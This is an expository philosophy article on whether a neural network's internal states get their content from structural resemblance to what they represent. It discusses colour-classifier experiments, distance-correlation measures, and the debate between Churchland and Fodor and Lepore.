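# Does a neural network's internal state get its content from structural resemblance to what it represents?

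## Networks, content and structural resemblance: the background

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units joined by weighted connections. It turns an input, such as the brightness of each dot in a photograph, into an output, such as a person's name. In between, it passes through internal states that no programmer wrote by hand. Cognitive scientists and philosophers commonly describe these states as representations, saying for example that one pattern of activity stands for red and another for a particular face. Structuralism about content is a theory of what makes such descriptions true. On this view, an internal state is about a colour or a face because the states, as a group, stand in relations that match the relations among the colours or faces, much as distances between marks on a map match distances between towns.

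Structural ideas about representation have had defenders since at least 1991, and Artiga (2026) lists about a dozen of them. Artiga also quotes the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, who sees "an emerging consensus" in favour of a structural understanding of representation in cognitive explanation. But someone can agree, as part of this consensus, that structure matters to representation and still deny that it determines what a state is about.

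### A small colour classifier

Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie, two philosophers at the University of Adelaide, defend structuralism. In *How do Connectionist Networks Compute?* (2005), they trained a series of networks to sort coloured chips into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The input is a reflectance spectrum, which records how much light a chip reflects at each of 61 wavelengths from 400 to 700 nanometres. Each network is small enough to describe completely. It has 61 input units, one for each wavelength, a hidden layer of three units in the middle, and five output units, one for each colour name.

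Every unit has an activation, which is just a number. The spectrum supplies the activations of the input units. A hidden unit multiplies each of the 61 input activations by the weight of the connection it arrives on, adds up the results together with a constant of its own (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function *f*, which commonly squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

h = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆₁x₆₁ + b)

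The output units do the same with the three hidden activations. Including a bias for each hidden and output unit, the network has 206 adjustable numbers, and their values determine how it responds to any spectrum.

Training sets those values. The weights start out random, so the first answers are no better than guesses. In a procedure called backpropagation, a program then feeds in one spectrum after another, compares the output activations with the right answer for that chip, works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, networks of this design assign the right colour to more than 90 per cent of the spectra. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, a master's thesis that O'Brien and Opie supervised, trained 120 similar networks with between two and 25 hidden units. These networks were right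 more than 99 per cent of the time on chips that were not used in training.

The hidden layer is the philosophically interesting part of the network. The designer decides what goes into the input units and which output unit goes with which colour, but training determines what the three hidden units do. The result varies from one run to the next because different random starting weights lead to different final weights.

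The three hidden activations can serve as coordinates, so that each chip corresponds to a point in a three-dimensional space called the network's activation space. A layer with 80 units has an 80-dimensional activation space with the same geometry. In a trained classifier, the red chips land in one region, the green chips in another, and so on. The average of the points for one category is its prototype. If three red chips produce the points (0.9, 0.2, 0.1), (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3, 0.1), the prototype for red is (0.8, 0.2, 0.1).

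Prototypes matter a good deal in the philosopher Paul Churchland's account of activation spaces, which Townsend reviews at length. Churchland holds that the distance between two prototypes reflects how similar their categories are, and that a point's distance from its category's prototype reflects how typical the represented item is of that category. This account is somewhat idealised, because in the classifiers Townsend plotted, the points cluster along the edges and in the corners of the space. A prototype taken as their average can therefore lie where there are few actual activation patterns.

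### Vehicles and their contents

A vehicle is the physical or computational item that represents something, and its content is what it is about, or what it presents as being the case. When the word "red" is written on a page, the vehicle is the three letters in ink and the content is a colour. In the classifier, the vehicle is a pattern of activation such as (0.8, 0.2, 0.1), and its content, if it has one, might be redness or *this chip is red*. The connection weights could also be vehicles, since they store what the network retains from one input to the next, but most of the debate concerns activation patterns. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, notes that researchers also use the term "vehicle" when they want to leave open what content an item has, or whether it has any.

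A state that has content can misrepresent, and any theory of content has to allow for this. For example, someone who looks at a white wall under a hidden red lamp may take the wall to be red. Their visual state then represents the wall as red when it is white.

Martínez separates two questions that a theory of representation might answer. The question of status is why some items count as representations while others, such as the colour of a neuron, do not. The question of content is what a given representation is about. Many theorists treat the two questions as relatively independent, though others think they need a joint answer.

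Much of the argument about neural networks depends on a further distinction within the content question, between what content something has and what gives it that content. Suppose an archaeologist finds two copies of an inscription in a script that nobody can read. By comparing the signs, she can conclude that the two inscriptions have the same content without knowing what it is. Even a full translation would not explain what it was about the signs and the people who used them that gave the signs this content rather than some other. Content determination is whatever explains this. An account can deliberately leave it out. Townsend quotes the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who wrote in 2007 that his own proposal about clusters of activation points describes which content a cluster has without trying to capture the factors that give the cluster that content.

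### Resemblance in properties and resemblance in relations

The oldest idea about representation is that one thing represents another by looking like it. A paint sample resembles a wall because both have the same colour. This is first-order resemblance, in which two things share properties such as colour, shape, size or weight. It does little to explain representation in neural networks, since nothing in the hidden layer of a colour classifier is red.

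Second-order resemblance does not need shared properties. It holds when relations among the items in one system match relations among the items in another, and it also goes by the names structural resemblance and structural correspondence. O'Brien and Opie (2004), in *Notes towards a structuralist theory of mental representation*, stated it in set-theoretic terms, and Townsend reproduces their definition. Let Sᵥ = (V, Rᵥ) be a system made up of a set of objects V and a set Rᵥ of relations on them, and let Sₒ = (O, Rₒ) be another. The relations may be spatial, causal, structural or inferential. The two systems have a second-order resemblance if one can set up two pairings, each of which may leave some items out:

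- the first matches objects in V with objects in O, so that no two objects share a partner;
- the second matches relations in Rᵥ with relations in Rₒ, again without shared partners.

The pairings must also fit together, so that if a paired relation holds among paired objects in V, the corresponding relation holds among the corresponding objects in O.

The easiest case is an ordinary map, where V contains three marks on paper, *a*, *b* and *c*, and O contains three cities, A, B and C. If *a* is nearer to *b* than to *c* on the paper, then A is nearer to B than to C on the ground. Both systems here involve the same kind of relation, distance. The relations differ in O'Brien and Opie's second example, a weather map. Its isobars are lines through places with equal atmospheric pressure, and the closer together they are on the paper, the steeper the pressure gradient in the air, though the paper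 itself has no such gradient.

The colour classifier could resemble its domain the way the weather map does. Let V contain the five prototypes and O the five hues, and pair the relation *closer in activation space* with the relation *more alike in hue*. If the prototype for red lies closer to the one for purple than to the one for green, and red is more like purple than like green, the pairing holds for these three hues.

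O'Brien and Opie acknowledge that the definition is weak, since it requires a match for only some objects and some relations. Mathematics has two stronger conditions. A homomorphism maps every object in V to an object in O and preserves all the relations defined on V. In an isomorphism, every object in each system is paired with exactly one object in the other, and the relational organisation of the two systems is identical. A town map is homomorphic to the town if every mark corresponds to a place and every relation among the marks corresponds to a relation among the places. If the map leaves out most of the houses, it is not isomorphic to the town. Philosophers who discuss second-order resemblance have often concentrated on isomorphism, which O'Brien and Opie think is too restrictive.

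### Measuring agreement between two arrangements

The set-theoretic definition gives a yes-or-no answer for whichever relations one picks. Experimenters usually want a degree of resemblance, and they want it for networks that may have different numbers of hidden units, so that no unit in one has an obvious partner in the other. Townsend uses a measure that Laakso and Cottrell published in 2000, which compares distances between activation points instead of the activations themselves. One gives both networks the same inputs, computes the distance between every pair of activation points in each network, and then computes Pearson's correlation coefficient, *r*, between the two lists of distances. The result ranges from −1 to 1. Here "distance correlation" means this measure, although statisticians use that name for a different measure of dependence.

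An invented example with four chips shows the arithmetic. Network 1 has two hidden units, and its activation points form a rectangle: red at (0.1, 0.1), yellow at (0.4, 0.1), green at (0.4, 0.5) and blue at (0.1, 0.5). Network 2 has one hidden unit, so its points lie on a line: red at 0.1, yellow at 0.3, green at 0.6 and blue at 0.8. The mean distance across the six pairs of points happens to be 0.4 in both networks, and the table shows deviations from that mean.

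| Pair | Distance, network 1 | Distance, network 2 | Deviation, network 1 | Deviation, network 2 | Product of deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red–yellow | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.02 |
| Yellow–green | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Green–blue | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.02 |
| Blue–red | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Red–green | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Yellow–blue | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

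The products add up to 0.06. The squared deviations add up to 0.04 for network 1 and 0.20 for network 2. So

r = 0.06 / √(0.04 × 0.20) ≈ 0.67

Nearly all of the disagreement comes from the pair blue and red, which are neighbours on the rectangle but at opposite ends of the line. Without that pair, the correlation would be 0.99. With real data the lists are much longer. The 627 chips in one of Townsend's datasets yield 196,251 distances for each network.

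Shifting, rotating or reflecting all the points of one network together doesn't change *r*, because the distances between them stay the same. Doubling all of those distances doesn't change *r* either, because Pearson's formula divides out the overall spread. This is mostly an advantage, since the orientation and size of an arrangement in activation space may be accidents of training.

Pearson's *r* also stays the same when the same amount is added to every distance in a list, which is less welcome because it can change the shape. Adding 0.1 to each distance in the rectangle gives 0.4, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6. No four points on a flat surface have these distances, but four points in the activation space of a network with three hidden units can, if they sit at alternate corners of a box. The distances in that tetrahedron and in the rectangle have a correlation of exactly 1, so a perfect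 score does not guarantee that one arrangement is a scaled copy of the other.

The calculation also doesn't depend on colour. It uses the labels only to pair up the rows, so *r* would still be 0.67 if the table had the names of four musical notes instead of red, yellow, green and blue.

### From similar networks to content

Measurements of this kind appear in arguments for four claims of quite different strength:

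1. Two networks resemble each other. Their activation points, for the same inputs or categories, have similar relative distances (between-network similarity).
2. A network resembles its domain. Its internal arrangement agrees with a description of the domain that comes from somewhere other than the network (network-to-domain similarity).
3. The network uses that resemblance. Its processing is sensitive to the matching relations, and they help explain why it succeeds at its task (exploited resemblance).
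4. The resemblance fixes content. The vehicles are about those items in the domain, and not others, because of the structural match (structuralism about content).

Evidence for one of these is not automatically evidence for the next. Townsend, who is sympathetic to structuralism, makes this point about the first two. His own colour networks agreed closely with one another, but he argues that a structural theory of content requires the representing system to resemble what it represents, and that similarity between networks performing the same task is not enough for this. He therefore needed a description of the hues themselves, and used equally spaced points on a circle.

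A network's internal states may resemble the domain without that resemblance affecting what the network does. Suppose the output units of a colour classifier respond only to which side of certain boundaries a hidden activation point falls on. If the whole blue cluster were moved further from the others without crossing a boundary, every chip would keep its colour name, even though the distances between blue and the other prototypes would have changed and might match hue less well.

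Even a resemblance that the network exploits might bear on status without bearing on content. Artiga describes the claim that exploiting a structural correspondence is one of the key features that make a mechanism a clear, central case of representation, and leaves aside the further proposal that such correspondences supply a theory of content. In Martínez's terms, the claim concerns status. One could accept it and still hold that something else, such as causal history or biological function, determines what the representation is about.

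Strong structuralism about content holds that structural resemblance always fixes content. Moderate structuralism holds that it does so in some cases, together with other conditions, such as that the system exploits the resemblance or that the vehicles have a certain function. Ruth Millikan's theory takes a moderate form. In *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, Shea summarises it as the view that an isomorphism between representations and the world is the basic representing relation, and that function has the secondary role of explaining how a representation can be wrong. Shea asks whether the isomorphism contributes anything substantive to the theory's explanations, and the same question arises for any moderate view that adds further conditions to resemblance.

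## Why similarity between networks does not settle what they represent

Philosophers began comparing networks with one another in response to an objection that Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore raised in 1992. Paul Churchland held that a mental state's meaning depends on its position in an activation space, a view Fodor and Lepore called state-space semantics. They asked how two people could ever share a thought if this view were true. No two brains have the same neurons with the same connections, so each brain has its own activation space, and it is unclear how a position in one space could mean the same as a position in another.

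### Content from the axes

In Churchland's early examples, each axis stands for a property, and a point's coordinate on that axis gives the degree to which the network represents something as having that property. *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (Fodor and Lepore 1999) discusses his three-dimensional sketch of a space for faces, in which one axis might give the width of the nose. Each position in this space describes a face, and faces that look alike lie close together. Townsend calls this approach microfeatural because it builds the content of a whole pattern from the contents of single units.

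The approach counts two concepts as similar if they occupy similar positions in the same space, and two spaces are the same only if they have the same dimensions. Fodor and Lepore objected in 1992 that the dimensions stand for properties, so one must already know when a dimension in one person's space means the same as a dimension in another's. They call this "just the old semantic identity problem back again", in a passage quoted in *How Can I Know What You Think?* (Laakso and Cottrell, 1998).

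Differences in belief make the problem worse. In their later paper, Fodor and Lepore imagine someone who thinks that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and someone else who has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's space has a dimension, nearness to Guadalajara, that the second person's lacks. The geometry alone does not determine how many such differences there can be before the two people no longer have similar concepts of Nebraska. Fodor and Lepore called this the problem of collateral information in a 1996 essay, quoted in Calvo Garzon's *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis* (1999). Much of what anyone knows about dogs is peculiar to that person, and a theory of shared meaning needs some way to set it aside.

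### From axes to relative positions

In 1998 Churchland stopped defining a point's content by what each unit's axis stands for. In the statement that Calvo Garzon quotes, a point's content depends on its position relative to all the other contentful points in the space and on its causal relations to stable features of the environment. For the first condition, it doesn't matter what each unit stands for, or even how many units there are. Two networks can meet that condition in the same way as long as their points form the same shape.

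Churchland took his measure of sameness of shape from Laakso and Cottrell, whose distance correlation showed close agreement among colour classifiers with different input codes and different numbers of hidden units. Laakso and Cottrell accept one part of Fodor and Lepore's charge, that the meaning of a representation depends on its relations to other representations. They deny the other part, that nobody could ever determine whether two spaces contain the same relations, because their own measure does this. They call the measure "a robust criterion of content similarity", and Churchland called their work "a decisive answer".

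The similarity measure answers part of Fodor and Lepore's challenge. It identifies a property that differently wired networks can have in common and gives a number for how far they share it. But Fodor and Lepore had asked about content. In their 1999 reply, they say that Churchland instead answered the question of how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states.

They object that he confuses two kinds of space. The axes of a semantic space are properties, such as nose width, while those of an activation space are units or neurons. Matching regions in two activation spaces show, at most, that two neural states are alike, and it takes a further argument to conclude that their contents are alike. Physicalism about the mind doesn't supply that argument. In its stronger form, it implies that two brains in exactly the same kind of state are also in the same kind of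 mental state, but it implies nothing about states that merely correspond to each other under some mapping.

Their examples vary in strength. In one, a person's semantic space has only three dimensions: hard–soft, black–white and heavy–light. A second person's space adds a dimension for animacy, and this person believes that rocks are more animate than turtles. The first space fits inside the second, yet the two people hardly have similar concepts of a rock. The example counts against a remark of Churchland's about fitting one space inside another. It is a weaker objection to the distance correlation, which uses every dimension of both spaces and would reflect the odd position of rocks on the animacy dimension.

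The other example is harder to answer. In it, a pattern of activity in a small group of neurons has the function of making an animal flee. If the same neurons, with the same connections to one another, were part of a larger brain, the pattern might no longer cause flight, or might have no function at all, because its effects and function depend on what else the neurons connect to. A comparison of activation points leaves out those outside connections.

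Fodor and Lepore also doubt that similarity of content would be much use even if we could measure it. Any two things are similar in some respect, and which respect can matter. Being comatose on one's deathbed is fairly similar to being dead, but a theory on which "Nixon is dead" might be true of a comatose Nixon gets the sentence's meaning wrong. Similarity can also fall short in explaining what people do, since someone who wants a diamond may have no use for a good imitation. A Churchlandian could reply that exact sameness of content is an ideal that people rarely reach. That may be right, but a correlation of 0.9 would not show whether the remaining disagreement is about something trivial or about the difference between being dead and being alive.

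### Five hues on a pentagon

Simple arithmetic, rather than an experiment, shows how closely networks can agree with each other while disagreeing with a domain. Five hues placed at equal distances around a circle in the order red, yellow, green, blue, purple form a regular pentagon in which neighbours are similar hues. Suppose two networks, each with two hidden units, have prototypes that also form a regular pentagon, but in the order red, green, purple, yellow, blue.

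In a regular pentagon there are only two distances between corners, the side and the diagonal. If the side is 1 unit long, five of the ten pairs of corners are 1 unit apart and the other five are about 1.62 units apart.

| Pairs | Hue circle | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red–yellow, yellow–green, green–blue, blue–purple, purple–red | 1 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| Red–green, green–purple, purple–yellow, yellow–blue, blue–red | 1.62 | 1 | 1 |

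The two networks have identical lists, so their distance correlation is 1. The mean of every column is 1.31. Wherever the hue circle is 0.31 below the mean, each network is 0.31 above it, and vice versa, so each network's correlation with the hue circle is −1.

Both networks can nevertheless classify colours perfectly. A straight line can separate any corner of a pentagon from the other four, and an output unit can implement such a line through its weights and bias, so five output units are enough to classify all five hues. The classification would still be correct if the chips of each hue were scattered a little around their corner.

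There are twelve ways to arrange five hues on a regular pentagon, ignoring rotations and reflections. One correlates with the hue circle at 1, five at 0.2, five at −0.2 and one at −1. All twelve allow perfect classification, and any two networks that share an arrangement correlate with each other at 1. So someone who knows only that two networks classify perfectly and correlate perfectly with each other can't tell which of the four correlations with the hue circle they have.

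A structuralist might object that −1 is also a kind of match, because the second-order resemblance is perfect if one pairs *closer in activation space* with *less alike in hue*. That is true of the arrangement at −1, but it does not help with the ten arrangements at 0.2 and −0.2, in which short distances go partly with similar hues and partly with dissimilar ones.

The example does not show whether training ever produces such networks. Real reflectance spectra carry information about which hues are alike, and training may well tend to preserve that information.

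### Other sources of agreement

If the domain doesn't explain why two networks agree, the labels that both learn may explain it. In an extended version of the pentagon example, 20 chips of each hue sit exactly on their corner, and one network has the order of the hue circle while the other has the opposite order. Their prototypes correlate at −1, yet the distance correlation over all 4,950 pairs of chips is about 0.55, because 950 of these pairs consist of two chips of the same hue, which are at distance zero in both networks. Learning to group chips by hue is therefore enough to produce a fair amount of agreement, even though the two networks differ on every relation between hues. Townsend found the same kind of gap in real networks, where small face classifiers agreed well over all their activation points but hardly at all over their prototypes.

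The hidden states might instead represent the training data. Some of the networks that Laakso and Cottrell trained received only each chip's position in a list ordered by colour, and nothing about the light the chip reflects. These networks agreed with one another about as closely as the ones that received spectra. Their hidden states could represent colours or stretches of the list, and the high correlation between networks is equally compatible with both.

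Architecture can also contribute to the similarity between networks. The activation space of a three-unit layer is a cube, and colour classifiers tend to use its corners. If every prototype sits in a corner, the only possible distances between two different prototypes are 1, 1.41 and 1.73, whether the network classifies colours or faces. Two networks with this design can therefore differ in fewer ways than their thousands of activation points might suggest.

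Neuroscientists face a version of this difficulty when they compare brains with artificial networks. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that incorrect inferences from similarity to mechanism could explain why comparisons of primate vision with deep networks have produced contradictory findings. Inferring content from similarity is even harder to justify, because two systems with the same mechanism might still represent different things.

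### What agreement with the domain implies

The reverse inference is safer. If two networks both match the domain, they must match each other to some extent. We can calculate the minimum from *a*, the correlation between the distances in the first network and those in the domain, and *b*, the same correlation for the second network. If we subtract the mean from each of the three lists of distances and rescale the results, each list becomes an arrow of length 1 in a space with one axis for every pair of items. The correlation between two lists is then the cosine of the angle between their arrows.

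If the first network's arrow makes an angle α with the domain's arrow, and the second network's makes an angle β, the two networks are furthest apart when they lie on opposite sides of the domain. The angle between them is then α + β. Since cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β, the correlation between the networks is at least

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If two networks each correlate with the domain at 0.89, their correlation with each other could be as low as 0.58. At 0.97 each, the minimum is 0.88. At about 0.71 each, the minimum is zero, so two networks can each seem to match the domain fairly well and yet be uncorrelated with each other.

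The formula is symmetric in the three lists, so it also applies when someone has compared only one network with the domain. If that network correlates with the domain at 0.89, and a second network correlates with the first at 0.93, the second must correlate with the domain at 0.66 or more. Similarity between networks is therefore useful evidence when one of them is already known to match the domain, but without a known match it sets no lower limit on how well either network correlates with the domain.

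The bound applies to a particular pair of networks and a particular description of the domain, not to a group average. If eight networks in a group of ten correlate with the domain at 1 and the other two at 0.45, the average is 0.89, but those two could correlate with each other at −0.6.

### Shared inputs and outputs as an anchor

A defender of Churchland can reply that nobody compares shapes alone. In both pentagon networks, a red chip produces the point in question, and that point activates the output unit for red. Perhaps similarity fixes content once the networks also share their inputs and outputs. Churchland's position allows this because his second condition concerns causal relations to the environment. To test whether two language-processing networks have the same concepts, he compares their trajectories, the paths their activation points follow as words come in, and pairs the paths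 "as identified by what sensory inputs activate them".

We can test which part of this combination determines what the points are about by varying one part while holding the other fixed. The twelve pentagons have the same inputs and outputs but different arrangements. In each of them, red chips produce the same corner, and that corner leads to the answer "red". By the standard of the reply, that corner is about red in all twelve, however badly the arrangement matches hue. We can also keep the arrangement and change the inputs and outputs. To do this, we replace the spectra with recordings of five musical notes, set the incoming weights so that each note produces one of the five old points, and give the output units the names of the notes. The geometry is unchanged, but the points now seem to be about notes. What the points are about therefore changed with the causal and functional relations,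 but not when only the geometry changed.

Fodor and Lepore make a similar argument against Churchland. They read him as allowing that the dimensions of a semantic space get their contents through causal relations to the world. If a representation of redness is about redness because red things cause it, they ask, why shouldn't a representation of dogs be about dogs because dogs cause it? The representations' relative positions in the space would then not help determine what either one is about.

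One answer is that the geometry determines only part of what a network represents. Inputs and outputs might determine that a point is about red, while the arrangement of points determines how the network represents red as related to other hues, for instance as more like purple than like green. The pentagon networks would then represent hues but misrepresent the similarities among them. This is a coherent form of moderate structuralism. But to apply it to a real network, we would need to know how the network's arrangement compares with hue and whether its processing is sensitive to the distances between points, and comparing it with a second network reveals neither.

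Churchland had another way to reduce the dependence on inputs. Townsend reports that he thought two networks' prototypes would usually match in only one way, so one could line them up by shape without a common reference point. A regular pentagon is an exception. It fits onto itself in ten ways, so any corner could stand for red. He may well be right about most shapes, which are less regular. But a unique match would only show which points in the two networks correspond, not what they represent, just as the archaeologist can pair up the signs of her two inscriptions without knowing what they mean.

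Causal anchoring can also leave content unsettled, a problem Calvo Garzon approaches through W. V. Quine's problem of translation. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so are undetached parts of a rabbit, so sensory contact with rabbits can't determine whether a foreign word refers to rabbits or to rabbit parts. Calvo Garzon argues that geometry might not determine it either, because a network trained on ordinary sentences about rabbits and one trained on contrived sentences about large undetached rabbit parts could have the same internal relations among their states. Churchland suspected that the contrived sentences would produce more complicated trajectories. At the time, neither had trained the networks that would settle the disagreement.

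### Networks with different histories

Calvo Garzon also objects that Laakso and Cottrell tested the measure under overly favourable conditions. Their networks had different input codes, but every code was a version of the same data. People learn from different data, yet a dog breeder and someone who has met only a few dogs can both tell a dog from other animals. Calvo Garzon argues that to solve the problem of collateral information, the measure has to show agreement between networks that have learned the same thing from different examples.

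He illustrates this with a network that learns to add two numbers, each between 0 and 0.5 in steps of 0.1. There are 36 possible pairs, and he says five well-spread pairs are enough to teach the network the whole function. A less representative set needs more pairs, and his example has 14, 12 of which have sums between 0.2 and 0.4. He expects two networks to match closely if both learn from well-spread pairs. If one of them learns from a skewed set instead, he expects them to match poorly, even when both learn to add correctly.

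He did not test this prediction. The addition network doesn't make it especially plausible, since two networks that have learned to add might well arrange the sums in the same order. Cottrell told him that the simulations were never meant to deal with collateral information. That seems fair, but then the simulations can't support the claim that people with very different experience have similar concepts.

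An experimenter can use the distance correlation to compare two networks that learned from different examples. One can train them on different chips and then show both a common set. The common set is necessary because, as Laakso and Cottrell say, one must be able to label each activation point by the stimulus that caused it. If two systems cannot receive the same stimuli, perhaps because one sees and the other hears, there are no items to pair.

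The natural way around this is to compare prototypes. Each network has one point for dogs, averaged over the dogs it has encountered, and another for cats, so the two networks don't need any examples in common. Churchland already thought of similarity in terms of the shape that prototypes form, and proposed a formula for comparing these shapes. Comparing prototypes also removes the agreement that arises merely because both networks group reds with reds.

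But averaging reintroduces some of the differences in experience. Suppose that two networks would give every individual chip the same activation point, but one has been shown mostly orangish reds and the other mostly purplish reds. If each prototype is an average over the chips its network has been shown, the two prototypes for red will differ even though the networks respond identically to every chip. Averaging also leaves far fewer distances to compare. Five categories yield only ten distances, and each prototype affects four of them, so a single misplaced prototype can change the result a great deal. Someone also still has to match the prototypes in one network with those in the other. In practice the experimenter does this with category labels, pairing one network's average for dogs with the other's, which requires knowing beforehand which animals produced which points.

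## The case for structural resemblance, and theories that do without it

Structuralists need a positive reason to think that the overall arrangement of activation patterns helps determine what each pattern represents. If a red chip causes a pattern, and that pattern leads to the answer "red", it seems natural to say that the pattern is about red, however the patterns are arranged. O'Brien and Opie offer a reason that starts from what makes a physical process a computation.

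### From computation to resemblance

O'Brien and Opie argue that cognitive scientists introduced the concept of computation to explain how a few physical systems behave intelligently when most do not. On one popular definition, a system computes if someone can pair its physical states with the steps of some mathematical function. They object that every law-governed system would then compute something, including intestines, microwave ovens and cups of tea. They propose instead that a computation is a causal process involving representing vehicles, whose contents shape its course.

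A digital computer satisfies this definition indirectly. Its symbols don't resemble what they stand for, and the machine responds only to their form, but its designers chose the rules so that the results make sense given what the symbols mean. An analog computer works more directly, because its vehicles resemble what they represent. O'Brien and Opie's example is a plot of a particle's velocity against time, where the area under the curve gives the distance travelled. If the particle moves at 3 metres per second for 4 seconds, the area is that of a 3 by 4 rectangle, so the distance is 12 metres. Measuring the area on paper gives the right distance because the heights and widths are proportional to the velocities and times.

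Townsend reports that O'Brien and Opie's 2004 chapter treats neural networks as analog computers too, and suggests that structural resemblance may power both what a network computes and how it behaves. Step by step, the argument is roughly this:

1. Content should help explain why a system behaves appropriately towards what it represents.
2. It can do this only if whatever fixes content also makes a difference to processing.
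3. Relations among activation patterns make a difference to processing. Distances in activation space correspond to physical similarities and differences among the patterns, which in a brain would be patterns of neural firing.
4. In a trained network, these relations match relations in the task domain.
5. Other things that might fix content, such as a pattern's causal history, are not present in the vehicles when the network processes them.
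6. Structural resemblance is therefore the best candidate for what fixes content.

A critic can deny that whatever fixes content must also affect processing. A vending machine accepts a coin because of its size and weight, but the coin's value depends on the mint that issued it, which the machine cannot detect. The value still explains why anyone built a machine that accepts coins of that size and weight. Similarly, the content of an activation pattern might explain why training shaped a network as it did, without acting on anything inside the network.

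The claim that relations among patterns affect processing is also less secure than it looks. A hidden layer has only one activation pattern at a time. When a red chip is in front of the network, the pattern for blue does not exist, so the distance between the two can't cause anything. The distance does limit how differently the next layer can treat the two patterns. Suppose an output unit has weights (3, 4, 0), a vector of length 5. If two hidden patterns are 0.1 apart, the sums that reach this unit can differ by at most 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. But patterns that are farther apart can still produce the same sum. For example, (0.8, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) are 0.5 apart, and both give 3.2. So the next layer must treat close patterns similarly, but it may treat distant ones similarly too. This is a reason to care which patterns lie close together, but a much weaker reason to care whether red is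 nearer to purple than to green.

Even where distances affect processing, a critic can object that their match with hue has no effect of its own, because the network's activations and weights would have the same effects if the hues were related in some other way. O'Brien and Opie would have to answer that the match explains why those effects amount to success. That answer is plausible, but it uses resemblance to help explain success, and their rivals also want content to explain success.

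### Resemblance in the weights

O'Brien and Opie themselves see a difficulty with hidden activation patterns. For a given spectrum, the weights between the input and hidden layers determine which pattern appears, so the patterns are "the products, not the source, of processing". The patterns do affect the output layer, but if content has to shape the process that sorts the spectra, the weights seem better candidates for carrying it.

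The philosopher William Ramsey argued in 1997, in a passage O'Brien and Opie quote, that nothing requires us to regard connection weights as representations. A symbol-processing program has separate rules for separate steps, while a network stores everything it has learned across all its weights. O'Brien and Opie trained 20 networks on the colour task, directly compared their hidden-layer weights in all 190 pairs, and found correlations scattered around zero, which seems to support Ramsey.

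They then looked at each hidden unit's fan-in, their term for the weights on all the connections into that unit. They trained networks with three hidden units to distinguish red, green and blue, using about 25 spectra of each, and plotted each fan-in beside the average spectrum of each colour. In the network they present as typical, one fan-in had the shape of the average red spectrum, another that of the green, and the third that of the blue. This helps explain how the network works, because for inputs of a given overall size, the weighted sum that reaches a hidden unit is largest when the input has the same shape as the weights. Each fan-in therefore acts as a filter for spectra of a certain shape.

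This is O'Brien and Opie's best example of a resemblance that has causal effects, because changing the shape of a fan-in changes how the unit responds. The example is limited, though, because they judged the match by eye and the network had exactly as many hidden units as colours. A network that sorts five hues with three hidden units can't have a separate filter for each hue. The resemblance is also between weights and the light reflected by chips of one colour. Since it doesn't involve the relations among red, green and blue, it doesn't support the idea that a prototype is about red because of its position among the other prototypes.

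### Detectors and structural representations

A filter for red light seems much like a detector, and some philosophers doubt that detectors represent anything. In *Demands on a representational theory*, the opening chapter of *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) complains that researchers increasingly use "representation" to mean little more than an inner or causally relevant state. He compares them with Copernicus, who kept the solid spheres that held Ptolemy's stars in formation as they circled the Earth every day. Copernicus no longer needed the spheres, because in his theory the Earth turned and the stars could stand still.

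Later in the book, Ramsey distinguishes two notions of representation. A receptor, or detector, is a state that regularly occurs in response to some condition. He doesn't think this is enough for representation, since the firing pin of a gun responds reliably to the trigger without representing it. A structural representation is part of an inner model, and the system uses relations among the parts of the model to deal with relations in the world, as a driver uses a map. Ramsey holds that representation helps explain the mind in older, symbol-processing theories but mostly not in newer ones such as connectionism, so his work doesn't endorse structuralism about neural networks.

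Many detectors also structurally resemble what they detect, so the distinction between detectors and structural representations may seem to disappear. O'Brien and Opie themselves illustrate second-order resemblance with a mercury thermometer, whose column is longer at higher temperatures. Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski defend the distinction in *Structural representations* (2017) by asking what explains the system's success. On their account, a structural similarity is causally relevant if changing the degree of similarity would change how well the system performs.

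A system can resemble what it responds to without depending on the resemblance. A thermostat's metal strip bends in step with the temperature, so the degrees of bending resemble the degrees of heat. But if an engineer swapped in a strip that bent irregularly and still closed the circuit at 18 degrees, the heating would work as before. A delivery robot with an inner map of a building does depend on the map's resemblance to the building. If someone exchanged two corridors on the map, the robot would get lost on some routes, and the more corridors they exchanged, the more often it would fail.

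By this test, the hidden layer of a colour classifier is closer to the thermostat, since many of the distances between its prototypes could change without changing any of the classifier's answers. But if another network used the same layer to find which of ten colour chips best matches a sample, its success would depend on those distances.

### Content that a system does not use

Robert Cummins instead reached structuralism from the possibility of error. In *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996), he distinguishes what a representation represents from its target, which is what the system applies it to on a given occasion. If a tourist in Melbourne navigates by a map of Adelaide, the map still represents Adelaide, and the tourist gets lost because the target is Melbourne. Cummins thinks this requires the map's content to be independent of how anyone uses it. If use determined content,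 using the map in Melbourne would help make it a map of Melbourne, and it would be harder to say what the mistake was. He therefore bases content on the representation's own structure, and holds that a representation represents whatever is isomorphic to it.

If content doesn't depend on use, a representation can have content that its system is unable to use. Cummins and colleagues call this unexploited content in *Representation and Unexploited Content* (2006). For example, a cyclist might read only the street names on a map and later learn to read the contour lines, which represented the hills all along. Cummins and colleagues argue that cognitive science needs to allow for unexploited content, and that theories which derive content from use or function cannot do so.

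A theory based on function can explain why the map's contours represented hills before the cyclist learned to read them, because a mapmaker drew them to show hills. Nobody drew the hidden layer of a neural network, so the same explanation isn't available for it. Townsend finds that his colour networks arrange the chips within a single colour in somewhat similar ways, although they were trained only to tell colours apart. He regards this as unexploited content, because someone could extract the information. But tree rings and footprints also contain extractable information, so concluding that the layer represents the information in it requires a structural theory of content, or something like one.

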